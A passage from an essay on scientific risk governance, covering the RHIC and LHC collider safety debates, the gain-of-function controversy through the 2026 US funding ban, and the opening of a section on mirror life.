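The Moon has had about 2 × 10²² collisions involving iron at RHIC's energy. The committee assumed that only one in a million of the resulting strangelets would survive being slowed by lunar soil, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁶ useful trials. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions are a hundred-thousandth of that.

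Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, pointed out that the Moon's survival did not prove RHIC safe, because the Moon could have survived even if RHIC was dangerous (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*). RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so a similar strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up.

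They turned instead to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, so any strangelets they made would drift slowly among the gas that later forms stars. A strangelet inside a star would consume it, and the star would probably explode like a supernova. If p is the chance that one collision makes a slow strangelet, the chance that a star contains one is about 10¹⁶ × p. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars and about five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half, so p must be below about 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would therefore carry a risk of at most 2 in 100 million.

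The supernova argument has a loophole too, which Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to start consuming the Earth, but decay long before a new star could form around it. They conceded that no purely observational limit was completely satisfactory. But the Moon argument still applies to short-lived strangelets, so a dangerous one would also have to form only in the unusual way that Dar and colleagues had imagined. The theoretical case against strangelets would have to be wrong as well.

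### Kent's objection

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to what the two groups said about their own numbers, though he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. In the first version of its report, the committee described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, remarked that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. After he complained, the committee removed the phrase, refined its calculation to 1 in 100,000 and declined to say what risk was acceptable.

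Kent later guessed how the mistake had happened. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have encountered about 10,000 dangerous strangelets by now, which it would be practically impossible to survive. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the risk from RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have encountered only about one, and it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving.

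Dar and colleagues made a different mistake. Their limit on the risk works out at 1 in 500 million per year, from which they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were that high, RHIC would be quite likely to destroy the Earth within that time.

Kent based his best-known argument on their main result, a limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk. He multiplied it by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. If RHIC were certain to kill 120 members of the public, he argued, no government would allow it to run. Most people consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number, so a limit of 2 in 100 million cannot be reassuring by itself. The same calculation with the committee's limit of 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000 expected deaths. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, told *New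 Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd".

Kent then worked out a possible limit consistent with British rules for nuclear waste sites. Those rules aimed to keep the risk of serious harm below one in a million per year for a group in which an accident might kill about five people. Killing everyone on Earth would mean roughly a billion times as many deaths, so the equivalent limit is 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and Kent wanted the real limit to be well below that. If future people count equally, the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living a century, the billion years the Earth has left would include 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive at once.

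Kent's multiplication is correct, but 120 is an upper bound, not a forecast. The observations are also consistent with zero risk, which current theory implies. His argument therefore shows that the supernova evidence was not sufficient by itself, but it does not affect the theoretical case. Kent accepts this explicitly in his companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

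His proposed limits would also be extremely hard to meet. *Probing the Improbable* uses the RHIC assessment to show that the chance of a flaw in a safety argument can matter far more than the tiny risk the argument calculates. Nobody can be sure to one part in 10¹⁵ that a physics paper contains no mistake. A laboratory would need several independent arguments, and even those might not be enough to meet the limits.

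Kent's more practical advice was to agree on the acceptable risk well before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to include people with no stake in the experiment in the debate. Neither happened at Brookhaven. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner noted that every member of the committee either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for his own work. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not ask the government to reapprove the project after the committee revised its claims, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the original report.

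### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN faced the same fears over its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a much more powerful machine, but this time the main worry was black holes. The Brookhaven committee had called an accelerator that could make them "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001, however, theorists suggested that the LHC might make one every second if space has extra hidden dimensions (Johnson, 2009, *The Black Hole Case*).

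A 2003 CERN safety study accepted this possibility but argued that such black holes would evaporate immediately, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this evaporation, and in 2004 two physicists called it an open question. CERN therefore needed a safety argument that would hold even if the black holes did not evaporate.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano studied whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could endanger the Earth. The usual safety argument was that cosmic rays had long struck the Earth without destroying it. They saw that this argument fails for black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, while one made by two opposing beams might stay. They therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast black hole, and found eight suitable white dwarfs, the compact remains of dead stars.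 Since these stars still exist despite being hit by cosmic rays, they concluded that the LHC posed no significant risk.

CERN's safety group relied on their work in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). The group concluded that either the survival of such stars ruled out stable black holes or the black holes would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. It also used data from RHIC, the collider that had caused the first scare, to strengthen the case against strangelets.

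Johnson shows that the safety claims grew stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance", the safety group found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's policy committee said the work excluded any possibility of danger. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that some risk remained and suggested raising the LHC's energy in small steps. Giddings and Mangano answered one of his two main arguments and ignored the other.

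Opponents also went to court. Wagner had already sued the US Department of Energy over RHIC, and in 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued the department again over the American contribution to the LHC. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed their case for lack of jurisdiction, without considering whether the collider was safe. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France.

### Why the money kept coming

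RHIC began running in 2000, although Dar and colleagues had expected it to start in autumn 1999. The scare probably didn't cause the delay, because the committee finished that September and saw no reason to wait. Johnson, who is critical of the laboratory, found that the criticism had no perceivable effect on it. Brookhaven had planned a ten-year programme, but RHIC was in its fifteenth year by 2015, after upgrades that greatly increased the number of collisions. Johnson gives no budget figures, so a small cut is possible, but a programme that had lost its funders' confidence is unlikely to have grown like this. The LHC also went ahead, even though most people in a poll that a CERN physicist described to colleagues in 2008 thought it wasn't worth the risk.

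Colliders kept their funding partly because physicists could answer the fear quickly. They had a well-tested theory and billions of years of natural collisions to compare with the experiment, and they published limits on the risk within about three months. Those limits were weaker than the physicists claimed, but they gave funders something definite to rely on. Experts later could not agree on any such limit for gain-of-function research.

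Brookhaven had also already built the machine, so cancelling it would have wasted a great deal of money for little saving. Drexler's supporters, by contrast, were asking for money to begin.

No rival group of scientists stood to gain from the fear either. CERN was the obvious competitor, but it planned similar experiments, and a finding that RHIC was dangerous would have threatened those too. Rivalry had hurt particle physics before. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant collider in Texas, after spending $2 billion on it. Its supporters partly blamed physicists in other fields, who had spoken against it in the hope of getting some of the money. Those physicists got none, and Johnson thinks particle physicists learned from this to stick together.

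Good evidence and a finished machine do not always protect a project, as Brookhaven's loss of its research reactor shows. But that reactor had actually leaked, and its opponents were prominent. The collider's critics were a few scattered individuals who had little influence over the laboratory's budget and could point only to a hypothetical particle.

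## Gain-of-function research: from the 2011 flu experiments to the 2026 funding ban

In 2011, two laboratories made versions of a deadly bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Virologists had no safety evidence comparable to the billions of years of natural collisions that collider physicists could cite for their machine. Scientists argued about such experiments for years without agreeing even roughly on the risk, and in July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for them.

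In its broadest sense, gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Biologists do this all the time, for example when they make bacteria produce insulin. In the policy debate, the term means work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives the usual reasons for such work: predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and preparing other countermeasures before an outbreak.

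### The flu experiments

By the end of 2011, the World Health Organization knew of nearly 600 people who had caught the H5N1 bird flu virus since 2003, and more than half of them had died. Almost all had caught it from birds. Some virologists thought H5N1 would never spread easily between people, because it hadn't done so after years of infecting them.

Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each tested this, partly with NIH money. They used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu in much the way people do. Both groups found that an H5N1 virus could become able to spread between the animals through the air.

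The researchers thought this result would persuade governments that H5N1 was a real pandemic threat and show the people who monitor bird flu which changes in the virus to look for. Critics replied that monitoring was too patchy for the information to be much use, and that a wild virus might become transmissible through quite different changes.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before he published the data, and told the audience he had done something "really, really stupid". He later told *Science* that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Reporters repeated these remarks, and in January 2012 *The New York Times* ran an editorial under the headline "An Engineered Doomsday".

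A few weeks later, at a meeting in Washington, Fouchier said that the virus spread less easily than seasonal flu and that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. By then many people had made up their minds, and this much calmer account sounded as if he was backing away from his earlier claims.

Fouchier meant to warn people about a threat from nature, not about his own research. Making the virus sound more frightening strengthened that warning but also made his experiment sound reckless. Drexler had a similar problem with grey goo, although grey goo was hypothetical and Fouchier's virus already existed.

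### Publication and the 2012 moratorium

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never recommended holding back part of a paper before.

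The board could only give advice, and this advice was hard to follow because public health officials and some researchers would still need the missing details, and nobody had a system for deciding who should get them. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting made up largely of flu researchers favoured publishing both papers in full. The board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

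On 29 March, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy for reviewing research that people could misuse. An agency could require a plan to reduce a project's risks and, if that was not enough, classify the research or end its funding (FAS 2012). The policy covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They extended it several times, and it lasted a year.

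This moratorium resembled the one biologists had observed in 1974 but had a different purpose. Berg's group had asked for a halt because its members worried about experiments that nobody had done yet. The flu researchers had already done theirs and still thought the work was safe and important. They paused so that they would have time to explain its benefits and governments could review their rules.

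The researchers declared their moratorium over in January 2013, at least for laboratories in countries that had settled their rules. On 21 February, the US government issued two documents setting out new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). Malakoff and Enserink (2013) reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* that the policies were a direct response to the controversy. Many scientists were pleased, but some advocates of tougher oversight were not.

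### Two groups of scientists

The argument might have ended there if not for accidents at several government laboratories in 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. The CDC also admitted that it had sent another laboratory a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1.

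In July 2014, the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a statement on these accidents. They noted that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening in American laboratories more than twice a week on average. They asked researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, and suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point. More than 200 people eventually signed the statement, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, became the group's best-known member.

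A rival group, Scientists for Science, formed within weeks. Its members, many of them working virologists, were confident that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely and that existing rules were strict enough. They preferred improving laboratory safety to banning types of experiment.

Some of the disagreement came from the scientists' different fields and interests. At Asilomar, the scientists asking for caution would have to work under the restrictions themselves. In 2014, many of those asking for a halt worked in epidemiology, public health or other parts of biology, and would lose nothing if the flu experiments stopped. That made it easier for virologists to say that their critics didn't understand the work. But virologists had grants at stake, and epidemiologists would have to deal with an escaped flu virus at least as much as virologists would.

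### Two estimates of the risk

In December 2014, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, published a rough estimate of the danger in the journal *mBio*. They calculated it by multiplying three numbers.

They began with the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected. High-containment laboratories in the United States had reported four infections over about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then took from models of flu outbreaks a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrollable epidemic. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to roughly 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

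To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect a large part of the world's population and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. These figures are averages over almost all years, in which nobody would die, and very rare years in which an enormous number of people would.

Fouchier replied in the same journal in early 2015. He estimated that work like his would let a virus spread beyond the laboratory far less often than once in 33 billion years.

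| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker gets infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year, the record of US high-containment laboratories | Far less likely, because of his laboratory's extra equipment and training |
| The infection spreads | 5% to 60%, from models of flu outbreaks | Far less likely, because of vaccines, antiviral drugs and isolation |
| Chance per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |
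| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | Below 0.05, even if a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion |

The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. The difference comes mainly from the choice of evidence for the first two steps, and hardly at all from disagreement about how bad a pandemic would be. Lipsitch and Inglesby started with how often people had become infected in laboratories they considered comparable. Fouchier thought those laboratories were not comparable, because the recorded infections involved bacteria, not viruses, and his own staff worked in a purpose-built facility, with vaccination against H5N1 and a plan to isolate anyone who might have caught it. He lowered his risk estimate for each of these safeguards in turn.

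Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may be unfair to a very good one. The upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also hard to believe. The 60% death rate comes from confirmed human cases of H5N1, which probably leave out many mild infections, and a virus that adapts to spread between people may become less deadly.

Fouchier's method has a much more serious flaw. It multiplies the safeguards together, which is correct only if they fail independently, and one mistake can defeat several at once. The scientists who received the CDC's contaminated sample, for example, thought they had a mild virus, so they had no reason to use the precautions for H5N1. *Probing the Improbable* criticised the collider estimates because an argument can contain a mistake. That criticism applies even more strongly here, because the chance that Fouchier overlooked something is much greater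 than 1 in 33 billion.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is therefore the more useful of the two, but it is better as a reason to investigate than as a measurement, because it rests on only four infections, none of them with flu. Even if their lowest figure were a hundred times too high, the expected toll would still be 20 deaths per laboratory-year, which few people would accept for an ordinary experiment without a very large benefit.

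### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

On 17 October 2014, the White House announced that the government would stop funding new gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. The Verge Today (2017) describes the purpose as giving NIH time to work out how best to review such proposals.

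The pause stopped 21 projects. Coronavirus researchers complained that it had halted work they needed to test MERS drugs and vaccines in animals. NIH later exempted 10 of the 21 projects, five on MERS and five on flu.

During the pause, NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of the experiments. There was too little data on human error in laboratories to produce the absolute risk figure that the Cambridge Working Group had asked for, so the firm's report of more than 1,000 pages mostly compared the experiments with work on ordinary flu strains. The biosecurity board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

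NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Its director, Francis Collins, said the research was important for developing strategies against rapidly evolving pathogens. Under a new framework, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH decided whether to fund them. Klotz and Koblentz thought the framework ended one stage of the H5N1 dispute, but perhaps not the whole dispute. They considered its principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

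NIH decided which proposals to send to the panel. According to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. These included flu projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The public learned of the approvals only when *Science* reported them in February 2019.

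The small number of reviews may reflect how few experiments of this kind there were, rather than a failure of the framework, but outsiders couldn't check because of the secrecy. Seven years after the H5N1 controversy began, the researchers at its centre had permission to continue, and their critics couldn't read the review panel's reasoning.

### Covid-19 changes the politics

The Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. NIH had funded some of the laboratory's work through EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation in New York. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes the NIH-funded studies as manipulating bat viruses only distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. Those viruses were therefore not its source,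 but this doesn't rule out an accident with another virus. Many virologists think the pandemic started with infected animals at a market, but the question remains unsettled.

Britschgi, writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that fear of a laboratory-made pandemic was once mainstream. After 2020, with research under suspicion of causing Covid-19, an opinion on gain-of-function research also became an opinion on who was to blame for the pandemic. Republican senators accused Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for the grant, of paying for the research that caused it. Fauci denied that the work in Wuhan was gain-of-function research under the government's definition. Critics thought his denial only showed how narrow the definition was, since NIH had never sent the experiments to the 2017 review panel.

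Scientists who had been worried since 2014 tried to use the attention to get better rules. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues, including Lipsitch and Inglesby, called for a "policy reset" in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* (2022).

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a new policy that required special review for more studies, though it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found unusual agreement about it. Lipsitch gave it an A minus because he found it clearer than the old guidance but thought the public would still learn too little about which experiments the government was reviewing. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had often warned against impeding useful research, also welcomed it, though she thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

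The 2024 policy kept the basic approach of 2017. NIH and other agencies would still choose which of their own proposals to send for higher-level review, and most research would continue. Wolinetz (2024) defended American oversight to a Senate committee that July, calling it arguably the most rigorous in the world. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the second Trump administration suspended it before then.

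### Executive order 14292

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed executive order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other "countries of concern", and in countries with too little oversight. It also paused such research in the United States until the government had a stricter policy. The White House fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, attributed Covid-19 to a probable laboratory accident and criticised the 2024 policy for relying on researchers to report themselves.

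The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on a disease-causing agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
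- making people more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

These outcomes closely follow a list in the March 2012 policy, which the government issued during the H5N1 controversy. That policy required a review of experiments on the list only if they involved one of 15 named agents. The 2025 order applied the list to any infectious agent or toxin and stopped funding for those experiments.

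Two days after the order, NIH announced that it would accept no new applications for this research. On 18 June, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) stated that the agency would end support for the foreign projects covered by the order and suspend the rest, with no exceptions. Researchers had until 30 June to check their projects and report any that NIH had missed.

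In July, NIH suspended 40 projects. About half of them studied tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills many people, but experts don't usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

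Critics of gain-of-function research also disliked the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who had called the order a "major step", told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu fitted the definition and should have been listed. He accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by not reporting them. Ebright is a committed opponent of this research, and nobody has shown that the staff acted deliberately. But the list included many tuberculosis projects and almost no virology, which was strange for an order that the White House had justified with Covid-19.

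The order had set a deadline of 2 September 2025 for the new policy, which the administration missed by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised NIH on the drafts until it let him go that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

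### The 2026 policy

The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 28 July 2026. The policy covers dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern", and divides each category in two.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes | Prohibited |
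| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: could potentially result in one of them | Allowed after an independent body confirms that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the institution's oversight |

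Research belongs in either of the first two rows only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The policy extends the order's outcome about human susceptibility to animals and plants. It also counts creating mirror organisms as making an agent more harmful. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern.

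Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits, and a single government-wide review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Previously, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided how dangerous it was. Agencies can ask for a faster review in an emergency or if the work is critical to national security.

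A researcher whose project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise or report it can lose current federal funding and be barred from all federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own, and a false statement can bring liability for defrauding the government.

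The policy replaced the 2024 rules, along with the oversight set up in 2012, 2014 and 2017. It doesn't ban privately funded research, and doing so would require a new law. But a university that receives federal life sciences money must report any such research it does with other funds.

The White House had complained about self-reporting, but the new system still begins with researchers judging their own work. They now have stronger reasons to be honest, because the review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. They also have stronger reasons to avoid borderline projects.

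### Objections and replies

Lipsitch and Gronvall, who had disagreed for a decade, both found fault with the policy. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford University, still wanted tighter control of risky research, but he said the ways officials might apply the new rules "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gronvall thought the administration meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Both had mostly approved of the Biden policy two years earlier.

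The policy's wording supports Lipsitch's complaint. A project with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes can get no money, while one that "could potentially" lead to the same outcome can get funding after review. The policy defines a potential outcome as one that experts would consider more than a trivial possibility, but it sets no threshold for a substantial risk. It also states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", yet includes a footnote instructing readers to weigh the possible benefits for medicine against the harm. Depending on how strict they are, officials could use that footnote to approve a good deal of research or ignore it.

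Vague wording matters more when the penalties are severe. A tuberculosis researcher who studies how bacteria become resistant to a drug, for instance, might reasonably wonder whether the work counts as "conferring" resistance, and choose another subject. Gronvall pointed out that scientists do experiments because they often can't predict the results. ASM (2026), the society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks.

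Other critics question whether a ban was necessary. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One possible gap is that an agency with an interest in the research controlled which proposals the 2017 panel saw.

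Supporters reply that the policy affects only a small part of biology. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research benefits society and that the policy reserves the closest scrutiny for work with extraordinary risks. HHS says that researchers can continue developing vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests under safeguards. Bhattacharya also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work and that some research is too risky to pursue, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

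The argument for an independent reviewer is strong, and Lipsitch and his allies had wanted something like it for years. The reassurance about vaccines is less convincing. The policy explicitly allows "essential" medical products, but vaccine research depends on earlier studies of how pathogens infect people and evade immunity, and some of these could fall under the seven outcomes. The first 40 suspensions show that officials can apply a broad definition to work that few people expected it to cover.

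### Effects so far

The clearest effect is that the suspended projects have not restarted. On the day of the release, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that everything it had flagged in 2025 would stay paused until NIH had its own rules and the new review body was in place. *Science* reported that NIH had since paused at least several more studies.

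One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish their rules and another gives them 180, so the deadline falls in either November 2026 or January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list for researchers with entries up to 16 November, included no such rules from NIH and still described the research as paused. Some laboratories have therefore gone more than a year without money for projects that may turn out to be acceptable.

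The effect on disease surveillance is harder to trace. In June 2025, NIH ended a network of research centres on emerging diseases. GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research, says this halted work in Uganda and Peru on viruses that pass from animals to people near forests. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that NIH brought the network back in October 2026 but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said conflicted with its purpose. Both decisions fit the administration's suspicion of virus research abroad, and some critics of gain-of-function research also think that collecting unknown viruses is dangerous. But neither GHTC nor SEJ attributes the decisions to the order or the 2026 policy, so these losses may have other causes.

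NIH is also preparing to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. In August 2026, it proposed a single biosafety policy for all biological hazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, 2026). If NIH adopts the policy, rules that began with recombinant DNA will cover every dangerous organism in NIH-funded laboratories, whether or not it has been genetically modified.

### The warnings, the pandemic and the election

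The scientists' warnings changed American policy several times before Covid-19. They led to the 2013 funding rules and, together with the accidents of 2014, to the pause. But each time, the government ended up with a review process that let most of the work continue. By 2019 officials were easing oversight. Without a pandemic, the two sides would probably have kept arguing about which projects a panel should review.

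The pandemic gave the subject a political force that calculations of expected deaths never had. The White House named Covid-19 as a reason for the order, and both Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had blamed gain-of-function research for the pandemic before they took office. Their claim carried political weight whether or not they were right, because millions of people had died and a laboratory accident was a possible explanation that anyone could understand.

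The pandemic alone did not produce a ban. In 2024, the Biden administration responded to it with a wider review of the research. The ban came after an election put critics of the research in charge of the agencies that funded it.

The early warnings probably influenced the scope of the ban more than the decision to impose one. The order's seven outcomes came from a policy written during the H5N1 controversy, and the 2014 campaign had made "gain-of-function" a familiar name for the danger. Without that policy or campaign, an administration angry about Wuhan could still have cut off money to China, but it would have had more trouble explaining why similar work in Wisconsin should stop too.

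The people who gave the warnings did not get the policy they had asked for. Lipsitch had wanted a careful estimate of the risk and narrow limits on experiments that could start a pandemic. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described his support for the 2025 order as cautious, and he liked the policy that followed even less. Virologists who resisted narrow limits in 2014 may also have hurt their own interests. The pause that year stopped 21 projects on three kinds of virus, while the 2026 policy requires every institution that takes federal life sciences money to check all its life sciences research against the new definitions.

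## Mirror life: scientists who stopped their own research

Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote that nobody should make such an organism. Several of them had been working towards one, whereas many critics of the bird flu experiments worked in other fields.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

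Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, which have the same parts but don't fit the same hand. Chemists call this property chirality. Life mostly uses only one form of each molecule. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars.

Handedness matters because molecules in the body work largely by fitting together. Natural enzymes, for example, can't grip a mirror protein to break it down, which Zimmer (2024) compares to twisting a jar lid whose thread runs the other way. Mirror proteins therefore last much longer in the body, and chemists hope to make long-acting drugs from them for diseases from HIV to Alzheimer's. The World Health Organization, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), says that mirror molecules are "not a focus of concern", though they may carry some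 risk.

A mirror bacterium would be much more worrying because it could multiply, and the properties that make mirror drugs attractive might protect it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, since mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, but then he considered the steps that come before antibody production. The cells that detect and seize invaders also rely on molecules with a particular handedness, so an infection might grow undetected. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the article that made the warning public, cited experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.

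Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, so it would have trouble finding food. But some simple nutrients have no handedness, and the 2024 article judged that many environments contain enough of them. The article also concluded that lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, could not be ruled out.

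### The 2019 workshop

In 1992, soon after chemists made the first mirror protein, a group writing in *Science* had already warned that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Few biologists took this seriously, because making one protein is so far from making an organism. Some even thought that mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church suggested in their book *Regenesis* that it would not interact with other life and so would contain itself. Church later signed the 2024 warning.

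In February 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) brought about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to a conference centre in Virginia to think of ambitious projects it might fund. Mirror bacteria were one of the most popular ideas, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalls, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool." The participants recommended funding several groups to develop tools and do preliminary experiments.

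The University of California, San Diego, soon announced a four-year National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for five scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. They would make mirror molecules with the eventual aim of "booting up" a mirror cell. Dillon put the grant at $4 million in *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, but the NSF (2019) lists it at about $2.8 million. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and the German research ministry also funded mirror biology, a broader subject that includes mirror molecules.

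The San Diego project had a bioethics panel and planned to assess the risks, but researchers in the field didn't know what to worry about. Osowski (2019) reports in *Unlikely gathering of scientists generates extraordinary research team* that NSF designed the workshop to mix scientists from disciplines that rarely talk to each other. But Glass says no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

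### How the researchers changed their minds

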